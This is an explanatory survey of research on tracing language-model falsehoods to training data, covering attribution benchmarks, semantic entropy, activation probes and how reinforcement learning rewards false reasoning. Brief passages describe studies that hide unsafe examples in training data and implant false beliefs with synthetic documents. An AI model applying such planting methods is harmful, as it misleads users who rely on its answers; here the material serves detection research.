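In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced the *Controlled Attribution Benchmark* to find out when attribution fails. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on facts about made-up functions, such as that f7 returns v7 for every input. The function names and answers were new tokens, so the model could only learn these facts from the fine-tuning documents. Another model wrote the documents, each about 140 words long, as tutorials, cheat sheets and other kinds of text. None of them used the wording of the test questions, such as "The output of f7(67) is".

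The main test had 50 facts, each with between 1 and 50 documents. For a fact with N documents, *recall* is the share of them that appear among the N highest-ranked documents.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
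| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK (2023) approximates an influence function by compressing each gradient into a short list of numbers. The published version uses 4,000 numbers, which explains much of the collapse in its recall, since a version with a longer list still had a recall of 0.51. EK-FAC's recall declined less but was more sensitive to the number of facts. With ten documents per fact, it fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts doubled from 50 to 100.

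Yu and colleagues then added one look-alike for every real document. Each is a single line, such as "The output of g7(52) is v7", that has the question's format and ends in the same answer but describes another function. TRAK's recall fell to 0.01 or less, even with the longer list, and EK-FAC's ranged from 0.01 to 0.18. BM25's recall was still at least 0.89, because the real documents contain the function's unique name.

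The decline in the table has more than one possible cause. Every model was trained for about 1,000 steps, which covered a fact's only document 200 times but each of 50 documents only four times. Recall also becomes a stricter test as N grows. To diagnose an error, we need only one genuine source near the top of the list, not all 50.

### Why gradients miss the right documents

The training loss for a token with probability p, −ln p, is also called *cross-entropy*. Its gradient is −∇p / p. Yu and colleagues compare it with the *negative log-odds*, −ln[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient is −∇p / [p(1 − p)]. Therefore

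gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) · gradient of negative log-odds

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of any token that the model predicts confidently. A token with a probability of 0.99 keeps 1% of its log-odds gradient, and one with a probability of 0.20 keeps 80%. Once a model has learned that f7 returns v7, it predicts "v7" with near certainty in the documents that taught it this, so the words that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the document's score, while unexpected wording elsewhere contributes a lot.

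TRAK's look-alike results show how large the effect can be. TRAK multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. This factor was 0.17–0.20 for the look-alikes, which the models predicted poorly, and below 0.01 for the real documents. The look-alikes therefore received roughly 20 to 30 times as much weight as the real documents.

Another problem is that averaging over a whole document dilutes the scores of the tokens that state the fact. Suppose five of a document's 240 tokens state the fact and score 1 each, while the others average zero. The document then scores 5/240, or about 0.02, and small random differences among the other tokens' scores can hide it. A look-alike has only about 12 tokens, so its average is much less diluted. If we average only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the real document scores at least 0.5.

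Yu and colleagues therefore computed the documents' gradients from the negative log-odds and scored each document by its top ten tokens. One test used the plain dot product of gradients, without a Hessian, on a model trained with look-alikes and 50 documents per fact. Recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the top-token scoring, 0.35 with only the negative log-odds, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, making both changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

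The fix is only partial. TrackStar reached only 0.13 with look-alikes. In a second task, the models learned made-up rules for sorting objects, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to the "Birch" queue, and were tested with questions that used new words such as "valise". On this task, average recall for EK-FAC, the best gradient method, rose from 0.19 to 0.55. The best number of tokens also varied with the task, and with real data we have no list of true sources for tuning it.

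### Why benchmarks disagree about keyword search

BM25 beat every gradient method in the original version of this benchmark, as it did when Chang and colleagues searched for passages that state a fact. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *DATE-LM*. They argue that earlier benchmarks favored keyword search because the supporting documents shared names with the questions. To remove this overlap, they replaced names in the documents with related but wrong ones, such as Microsoft with Google, so the documents stated consistent falsehoods.

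For Llama-3.1-8B, the keyword search method BM25 placed 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 63% for the cosine similarity of gradients, which ignores their length. For Pythia-1B, BM25 placed 31% and EK-FAC placed 47%. But the two methods were about level on mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on the first supporting document in the list, with 0.771 for BM25 and 0.766 for EK-FAC. For Pythia-1B, keyword search was therefore about as good as EK-FAC at finding one supporting document but worse at finding the rest.

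These results are compatible because keyword search works well when the source and the question share rare words, such as an invented function name, and badly when they do not. Yu and colleagues point out that the benchmarks also differ in their data, questions and tasks, so shared words may not explain the whole disagreement. For a myth about goldfish, most sources probably contain the word "goldfish", which favors BM25. It is harder to separate the pages that assert the myth from those that refute it.

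Another experiment by Jiao and colleagues suggests that gradients will not solve this. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and scored each method by the area under its precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. EK-FAC, a gradient-based method, scored 0.57 on Pythia-1B. When the ordinary data also contained safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style, its score fell to 0.31. The score of WildGuard, a classifier applied to the text itself, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. A page that debunks a myth similarly resembles one that spreads it, so somebody still has to read the documents that an attribution method returns.

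### Removing documents and training again

Benchmarks of this kind check whether a method finds documents that state a fact. To check whether those documents caused the answer, researchers have to remove them and retrain. Removing a single document rarely gives a clear result, because the random order of the data can change a model more than one document does. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that single examples had tiny effects on a small network trained on data about concrete, and that these effects became visible only after a very large number of training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of 50 examples that took 2,550 runs. Each of 50 random seeds required one run with all the data and 50 that each left out one example.

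Removing a group of documents gives a more stable measurement than removing one document, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025). It also measures something different, since removing one of many similar documents may have no effect. In a toy example from *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), only a point with no similar points had any effect on a small network.

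The *Shapley value* avoids these zeros by averaging the effect of adding a document to each subset of the data. If any one of 700 pages is enough to teach a model a myth, each page has a Shapley value of 1/700, and these values add up to the whole effect. But calculating them exactly would mean training a model on every subset, and each page's score would still be very small.

Yu and colleagues tested data attribution on real facts. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on about 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, then chose 50 facts it had learned. Annotations in the dataset identify 11,522 examples that state these facts. The researchers removed either those examples or the same number chosen by an attribution method, and retrained the model. Models retrained on all the data correctly answered an average of 86% of the questions about the 50 facts. The table shows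 how many percentage points accuracy fell from that average.

| Examples removed | Share of annotated sources removed | Fall on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same types |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated sources | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Chosen by TRAK | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| Chosen by TRAK with negative log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
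| Chosen by EK-FAC with both changes | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |

Removing every annotated source lowered the model's accuracy on these facts by only 9 points, or about a tenth. Removing the data selected by EK-FAC with both changes lowered it by 46 points, even though that data included barely a quarter of the annotated sources. Using the negative log-odds therefore also helped on data the researchers had not designed for the purpose, although using only the top tokens made little difference here.

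The model didn't necessarily guess nine-tenths of the answers, since the annotations may have missed sentences that state the facts, and the model may have partly known the facts from its original pretraining. The last column suggests that removing the examples EK-FAC chose had a large effect partly because some of them taught the model how to answer a type of question. Without them, the model also got worse at other questions of that type.

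Retraining can therefore mislead us about where a false answer came from, too. If the answer disappears after we remove the most influential documents and retrain, we know that those documents contributed to it, but not that any of them stated the falsehood.

### Methods that follow the training run

An influence function uses only the finished model and assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which large models rarely reach. *Trajectory-based* methods instead follow the effect of a document from the step at which the model read it. In one common version, the influence on a query z_q of a document z_m read at step t is

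η · ∇L(z_q, θ_T)ᵀ · (I − η H_{T−1}) · … · (I − η H_{t+1}) · ∇L(z_m, θ_t)

Here θ_t stands for the parameters at step t, T is the number of steps, I is the identity matrix and H_t is the Hessian at step t. The *learning rate*, η, sets the size of each step and is constant here for simplicity. Each factor in parentheses describes how one later step changes the document's effect. Small errors in these factors compound. If each of 100 later steps shrinks the effect by 1%, 37% of it remains at the end, but if we estimate the shrinkage at 2% per step, we get only 13%.

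In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured such errors by leaving an example out of a single training step, repeating the rest of the run exactly and comparing the real effect with the estimate. They found that one large error comes from the formula's assumption that training takes plain gradient steps. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which scales each parameter's step separately and carries over information from earlier gradients.

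Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and real effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested. (A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.) For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

Deng and colleagues studied the remaining error in detail in smaller networks. It grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left after an example was used. Estimates for examples the model trained on just before the end were nearly perfect. If the same holds for pretraining, a myth that appears early in training will be among the hardest to trace, because the formula has to estimate its effect over most of the run.

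### Whether different methods agree

If several methods identified the same documents, we might trust the result more. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares how 12 methods ranked 1,000 random training documents for each of 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods use four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words.

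Methods that use different kinds of information mostly ranked documents differently. Rankings from gradients were almost uncorrelated with rankings from embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that use the same kind of information. For methods that use different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between embeddings and shared words. The test was lenient, because a method that reliably reversed another's order would also have counted as predicting it.

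Some disagreement between methods is reasonable, since a document can state a fact without having much influence, or have influence without stating the fact. Agreement between two gradient methods doesn't prove much if both have the same weakness on confident tokens. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could try several methods and report only the one that supports their preferred conclusion. For example, a developer accused of training on false medical claims might choose a method that finds none.

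### What a missing source means

Popular misconceptions meet most of the conditions that make attribution fail. Many pages repeat them, models often learn them well, and pages that refute them resemble pages that assert them. A list of proponents that doesn't include the false claim is therefore weak evidence that the model generalized.

We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose that half of a model's false answers are inherited. For these, a method lists a page with the false claim 10% of the time. For errors of generalization, it lists a page that wrongly appears to make the claim 2% of the time. If we find no such page, the probability that the answer is inherited is

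0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98) = 0.48

This is only slightly lower than the initial 0.50. If we do find a source, the probability that the falsehood was inherited rises to 0.10/0.12, or 83%. If the method found a source for 95% of inherited falsehoods, failing to find one would lower the probability to about 5%.

Real corpora are also far larger than the benchmarks. On the invented functions, the published version of TRAK ranked a true source above a randomly chosen other document 80% of the time. At the same rate in C4, which has 365 million passages, an average of 73 million irrelevant passages would rank above a true source, too many for anyone to read.

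Searching the corpus and then estimating the influence of the matching documents is safer, but the estimates have to cover those documents as a group. As in the earlier example with 700 pages, their separate effects can add up to much less than their joint effect. Retraining a smaller model without the group would give stronger evidence, though a small model may not learn the same claims as a large one.

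### Answers that have no source

Attribution methods can also make the opposite mistake and find a source for an answer that has none. They rank documents for any answer, including a birthday that the model made up, so some document always comes first. The tests on invented functions, altered names and planted falsehoods all use things that the model learned from particular documents, so they measure how often a method misses a real source but not how often it credits a document for an answer that has no source.

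Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, come closer by tracing whole sentences that a model wrote. They point out that such a sentence may mix facts and style from many documents, so there is no correct source to compare the attribution with. Their method trains one copy of the model to make the sentence more likely and another to make it less likely, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies.

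To check the method, Berdoz and colleagues retrained a small model on literary texts without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages for each of four sentences. The model's loss on those sentences rose more than when they removed passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or an embedding search. This suggests a method can find influential text even when no single passage is the source. But four literary sentences are a very small sample, and the test did not measure whether the method could distinguish a copied claim from an invented one.

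Researchers could easily build a direct test from the benchmark of invented functions. They could leave out every document about some of the functions, ask the model about those functions, and record how often an attribution method ranks a convincing but irrelevant document first. Without such a measurement, we don't know whether the 2% in the calculation above is realistic.

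## Telling the origins apart without the training data

People who use a commercial model can rarely see its training data or parameters, but they can ask it the same question many times. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, which was a strong hint that it was guessing. A model that has learned the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory should answer "three seconds" nearly every time, however we phrase the question.

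### Semantic entropy

Two answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning, so comparing them word for word would make a model look less consistent than it is. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead. They first draw ten answers to the same question. A second language model then compares the answers, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. In reply to a question about goldfish memory, "three seconds" and "goldfish remember things for three seconds" belong together. Finally, the researchers calculate the entropy of the groups:

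semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c. If the model's probabilities are not available, P(c) can be the share of the ten answers in that group, which works about as well.

| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten mean "three seconds" | −1 · ln 1 | 0 |
| Three groups, with six, three and one answers | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 |
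| Ten different birthdays | −10 · 0.1 · ln 0.1 | 2.30 |

The entropy measured from ten answers cannot exceed 2.30. A model that spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates would have a true entropy of 5.90, but ten samples are enough to see that it has no settled answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They report the *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording.

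These scores measure how well the method finds errors, not how well it identifies their origin. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. (Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite, an error that recurs in every phrasing.) Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude consistent errors learned from bad data, such as common misconceptions, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. These failures can be just as consistent as the learned errors, so low entropy doesn't show whether a false answer is inherited.

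### Stable errors without a false source

A model that answers "Dubai" whatever the event, because a frequent fact overshadows a rarer one, will keep giving that answer across samples. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* tested this in its surname experiment, where all the training biographies were accurate, so the models could not have inherited their errors.

Suppose a surname determines the university with probability 0.9, and there are 100 universities. A model that has learned this pattern exactly gives the usual university a probability of 0.901 for a new person with that surname. If we draw ten samples, all ten will name that university about 35% of the time, even if the person went somewhere else. Without the correlation, ten matching answers would almost never occur.

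The researchers tried several ways of detecting false answers, including the model's uncertainty about each token and probes of its activations. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but most failed when the correlation was 0.9. The researchers could not control the training data of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, so they counted how often the names in a question and its answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The models' answers were more consistent over ten attempts when the names appeared together more often.

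*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that looks similar. When asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered "baseball" three times, but he plays football. The mistake may have come from a web page, but the model could also have produced it by associating a Japanese name with a sport popular in Japan.

Estimates of how many errors are stable vary widely, partly because researchers define stability differently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of one Llama model's false answers were identical in all ten samples. Darshan and colleagues required only two of three samples to agree, and found shares from 16% to 77%, depending on the model and the question set. Stability depends heavily on the model as well as the question. Two of their models both failed on 347 questions. On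 181 of these, the first model repeated its error while the second model's answers varied, and both repeated an error on only 67.

The share of errors that stay the same between samples also depends on model size. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Semantic entropy detected stable errors no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. This difference is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers sorted the errors by consistency, which semantic entropy also measures. They suggest that misconceptions in the training data might cause the stable errors, but they did not test this.

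### Unstable errors with a false source

An inherited falsehood can also vary between samples if the corpus contains both the false claim and its correction. The idealized model that learned a myth from 700 pages and the correct fact from 300 repeats the myth 70% of the time. Its semantic entropy is 0.61, and ten samples all repeat the myth only 2.8% of the time. Real models could behave similarly, since GPT-2 XL retained both versions when researchers fine-tuned it on conflicting facts.

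The result also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Changing it can make the same model look more or less certain of a myth without changing what the model has learned. At a temperature of 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. At 0.5, which Tan and colleagues used, it squares the probabilities and rescales them. If each answer is a single token, the myth's probability then rises from 0.70 to 0.84, and all ten samples repeat the myth about 18% of the time.

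Rewording the question, as Kim and colleagues propose, can give evidence that the model doesn't simply lack the knowledge, but the training data may still have contained the false claim.

### Agreement between models

If several models give the same wrong answer, they may have learned it from the same web pages, or they may generalize in the same way. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2025) tested the second possibility with questions that have no true answer. Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts that do not exist. One question asked which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction". The model that wrote each question also chose a "correct" answer, and the other models then tried to answer the question.

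The models matched the chosen answer 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The rate rose to 86% when the writer had first composed a paragraph about the invented concept, even though the models answering the question never saw that paragraph.

Some of this agreement came from clues in the questions. In the second set, the "correct" option was often the longest. The researchers answered 340 of the questions themselves and scored 35% on the first set and 55% on the second, so the clues probably do not explain all of the agreement. Web searches for over 90% of the concepts found nothing relevant, so the models probably had not read about them.

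Zhou and colleagues think the models agree mainly because their training data overlaps. The data did not contain the answers, but models that learn from similar text seem to extend it in similar ways. Most older models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, scored close to chance. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as their post-trained versions, so the agreement does not depend on post-training.

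Real questions may produce less agreement. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. If most stable errors were popular myths from the web, we might expect more overlap. However, the Llama model is five times as large and may have known more of the answers.

A falsehood shared by two models is stronger evidence of a common source when it is arbitrary. Two models that guess a birthday at random will agree about once in 365 tries, so a shared wrong date would suggest a common source. Real models favour some dates, such as 1 January, so the true rate is probably higher. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is good evidence of inheritance because models are unlikely to invent such an odd phrase independently. "Baseball" is weaker evidence because two models could much more easily guess it independently.

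### Missing facts and failed recall

A model may give a false answer because it never learned the fact or because it failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues distinguish these cases without looking inside the model in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it more than half the time. They then asked about the same fact without the text, in different words and in both directions. For example, one question might ask where Oasis first played, and another which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

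GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. In models with built-in reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of those they had not encoded. A false answer that disappears when the model reasons is therefore more likely to come from a failure of recall than from a gap in its knowledge.

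Reversing the order of a question affected recall more than rewording it did. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the original text, but 74% when the question reversed it. The same may be true of falsehoods, so a model that repeats a false claim only when asked in one direction is not necessarily guessing.

This test can show that the model learned the correct fact, but not that it never learned a false one. The facts came from Wikipedia, so the results may not apply to topics that Wikipedia covers poorly.

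### Signs inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can check whether an answer relied on information the model has stored about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, did this for 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer *associated* if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average. For example, a model might answer "Chicago" because so much text connects Obama with that city. Errors that depended less on the name, such as answering "Portland" for an unknown Brenda Johnston, were called *unassociated*.

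Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The activations for the subject's name were about as strong in associated errors as in correct answers, but about 5% weaker in the middle layers for unassociated errors. The table shows how well three signs separated each kind of error from correct answers.

| Sign | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
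| Probe of the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that these signs mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. A weak response to the name is a fairly good sign of a guess. A strong response is ambiguous, because the answer "Chicago" could come from a page that gets Obama's birthplace wrong or from many accurate pages about his career. The researchers did not check the training data, so their two categories are not the same as inherited falsehoods and errors of generalization.

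Experiments on errors of known origin support this caution. Probes failed on the surname errors, none of which were inherited. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims with synthetic documents, so those errors were inherited, and probes usually classified them as true. A false answer that a probe classifies as true could therefore have either origin.

A probe that contradicts the model's answer is also hard to interpret, because the conflict doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stored the truth but states a falsehood. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such conflicts in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and found that in most cases either the probe or the model's answer was uncertain.

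### Attribution with limited access

An outsider who has the training data but not the model can train a substitute on the same data and apply an attribution method to the substitute. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that this works well if the substitute has the same general architecture as the original, even if its size differs. It failed with a different architecture, even when they trained the substitute to imitate the original's outputs. Even an untrained model gave somewhat informative scores if it had the right architecture.

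This method is most useful to companies that fine-tune a commercial model on their own documents. They know which documents they supplied, so they could fine-tune an open model on the same documents and use it to look for the source of a false answer. But the method doesn't help when the source is in a private pretraining corpus. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. These summaries could suggest which public collections to search, but attribution requires the documents themselves.

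### How far the signs shift the odds

Suppose half of a model's false answers are inherited and 90% of those stay the same across samples. The value of a consistency test depends on what share of generalization errors also stay the same. For that share, the table uses 12% and 60%, which are within the range researchers have measured for errors of all origins, and 90% for comparison.

| Errors of generalization that stay the same | Probability of inheritance if answers agree | Probability of inheritance if answers vary |
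|---|---|---|
| 12% | 88% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

If the middle row is realistic, varying answers are better evidence of a guess than matching answers are of inheritance. But this assumes that inherited falsehoods are usually stable. If corrections in the corpus made only half of them stable, matching answers would lower the probability of inheritance slightly, from 50% to 45%.

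None of the experiments described here measured both rates in the same model. The surname experiment contains only errors of generalization, and Slocum and colleagues' experiments contain only implanted falsehoods. The two sets of experiments also used different models and questions, so we cannot combine their results into a reliable estimate.

The subject of the question may be a better guide than how consistently the model gives the same answer. A web search quickly shows that many people repeat the goldfish myth, so a model that repeats it probably inherited it. Few people have any reason to publish a false birthday for a computer scientist. Even if a model gave the same wrong date ten times, it might have made the date up, since small models trained on invented biographies made confident predictions about people they had never read about.

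## When a model's own errors become training data

Few people would publish a false birthday for Adam Tauman Kalai, but a website that uses a language model to write short biographies might. If DeepSeek-V3 wrote his biography and gave the date as 15 June, that would be an error of generalization. If another developer then trained a new model on that page, and the new model repeated the date, the same error would be an inherited falsehood.

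A model can also train on falsehoods it generated, even if they never appeared on the web. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it has just written.

### False reasoning behind right answers

For each training question, the model writes several attempts, called *rollouts*, each containing reasoning and a final answer. Usually, a program checks only the final answer, and training then makes everything in the successful rollouts more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both claims and correctly answers "Mount Everest", but the false claims are still part of the rewarded rollout.

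In samples of rollouts that reached the right answer, between 27% and 55% of the reasoning sentences contained a falsehood, depending on the model and the questions.

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two sets of 3,609 questions. One set came from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and the other from QuALITY, which asks about particular articles and short books. The researchers first pretrained the models further on these texts, then had them answer from memory. For each training question with both right and wrong rollouts, they picked one right rollout and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement in its reasoning. They made this statement one of four options in a multiple-choice question, which they put to checkpoints, versions of the model saved at regular intervals during training.

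The *memorization score* of a falsehood h compares how often the model chooses it before and after training on it:

m(h) = [1/(T − p)] · Σ a(Mⱼ, h) − a(Mₚ, h)

Mₚ is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the rollout, and the sum covers the T − p checkpoints after it. The value of a is 1 if the checkpoint chooses the falsehood and 0 if it does not. If a model does not choose the falsehood at checkpoint 2, then trains on the rollout and chooses it at four of the six remaining checkpoints, the score is 4/6 − 0, or about 0.67.

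Models often become more confident during reinforcement learning, which could raise these scores even if no falsehood was rewarded. As a control, the researchers collected falsehoods that the models produced on 1,000 questions held out of training. They also scored falsehoods from rollouts with wrong final answers. The table gives the average change over the six models, in percentage points.

| Source of the falsehood | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
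|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with right answers | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Held-out questions | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Rollouts with wrong answers | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Recall of the rewarded falsehoods rose for every model on both datasets, by an average of 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for the held-out falsehoods. The models also trained on rollouts with wrong answers, but training made those rollouts less likely, so the reward seems to cause the increase in recall.

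Retracting a false statement made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the average score was 3.8 for falsehoods that the model retracted later in its reasoning and 3.9 for those it did not retract.

Falsehoods from harder questions had higher scores. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this comes from GRPO, the training algorithm they used, which compares each rollout's reward with the others for the same question:

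advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces the rollout. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and one rollout in eight is right, that rollout has an advantage of 2.65. If seven in eight are right, each of those seven has an advantage of 0.38. A lucky answer to a hard question therefore gets about seven times as much reinforcement as a routine answer to an easy one, and so do any false statements in the reasoning before it. Scores were similar with PPO, another common algorithm that rewards only the outcome.

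The researchers also replaced one option with "None of the above". After training on a rewarded falsehood, models chose this option an average of 7.23 percentage points less often. On held-out questions, the average change was only 0.07 points.

### How much of the error the training adds

Just before the relevant training, the models already chose these falsehoods about 74% of the time on QuALITY and 40% on TriviaQA. Afterwards, they chose them about 79% and 44% of the time. Training on the rollouts accounts for only about 7–9% of the later figures under the earlier measure of inheritance, which is the share of a false answer's probability that disappears without the false text. This estimate is rough because a model that guesses among four options picks the falsehood a quarter of the time. Still, most of the tendency to choose the falsehoods came from whatever had led the model to invent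 them.

Atmakuru and Goyal warn that their multiple-choice scores do not measure how often a model would state a falsehood in an ordinary answer. They therefore tracked the probability of each falsehood given only the original question. After training, this probability rose sharply for rewarded falsehoods, with no comparable rise for held-out ones, which makes it less likely that the multiple-choice format produced the effect. But they did not count false answers in free writing. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in leading commercial models is unknown.

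When training continued for a second pass through the questions, the models generally kept the falsehoods they had learned in the first. A *KL penalty*, which penalizes large departures from the starting model, lowered the QuALITY score by only 0.52 points. The researchers did not test a remedy. Checking every sentence of the reasoning would take considerable resources, and penalizing each false one might make the model less likely to try out ideas and reject them, which helps in mathematics.

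Over two passes, accuracy on new questions rose by about 9 points on QuALITY and 3 on TriviaQA while the models were also learning falsehoods, so a developer who tracked only the accuracy of final answers would miss the problem. The effect on a finished assistant also depends on the rest of its training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Yao and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucinations, while either stage alone tended to increase them.

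### True facts that lead to false answers

Fine-tuning on true facts can damage what a model already knows, as it did in the experiments with invented biographies. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this with real facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first tested which facts a version of Google's PaLM 2 already knew, counting a fact as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 170 attempts. Then they fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

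The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. They did little harm while it had learned only a few of them. As it learned more, its accuracy on other questions fell in a nearly straight line, by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the training set that consisted of newly learned facts. When all the training facts were unknown, the model's accuracy on separate facts it had reliably known before was 95.6% if the researchers stopped training early, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training set. When they trained it on facts it had sometimes got right, that accuracy stayed above 97%.

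One explanation is that training rewards the model for giving a definite answer even when it cannot connect the question to anything it knows. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the model then learns a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest loss over all the unfamiliar examples. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new questions it could not answer, the model's predictions moved towards B and C, whatever the right answer was.

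Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. Declining to answer scored −3 under one rule and 0 under another. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 · 2 − 0.75 · 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, models trained under the first rule guessed, while models trained under the second declined to answer.

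*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* disputes that this habit is the main reason models forget facts. In its experiments, a model learned the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had realistic names like "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, so if a habit of answering without knowledge caused the forgetting, both should have produced it. But with a million places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the codes never lowered it by more than about 4. Partly realistic names fell in between. The damage therefore seems limited to old facts that the model represents much like the new ones, so that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" can lead the model to place Milan in Greece.

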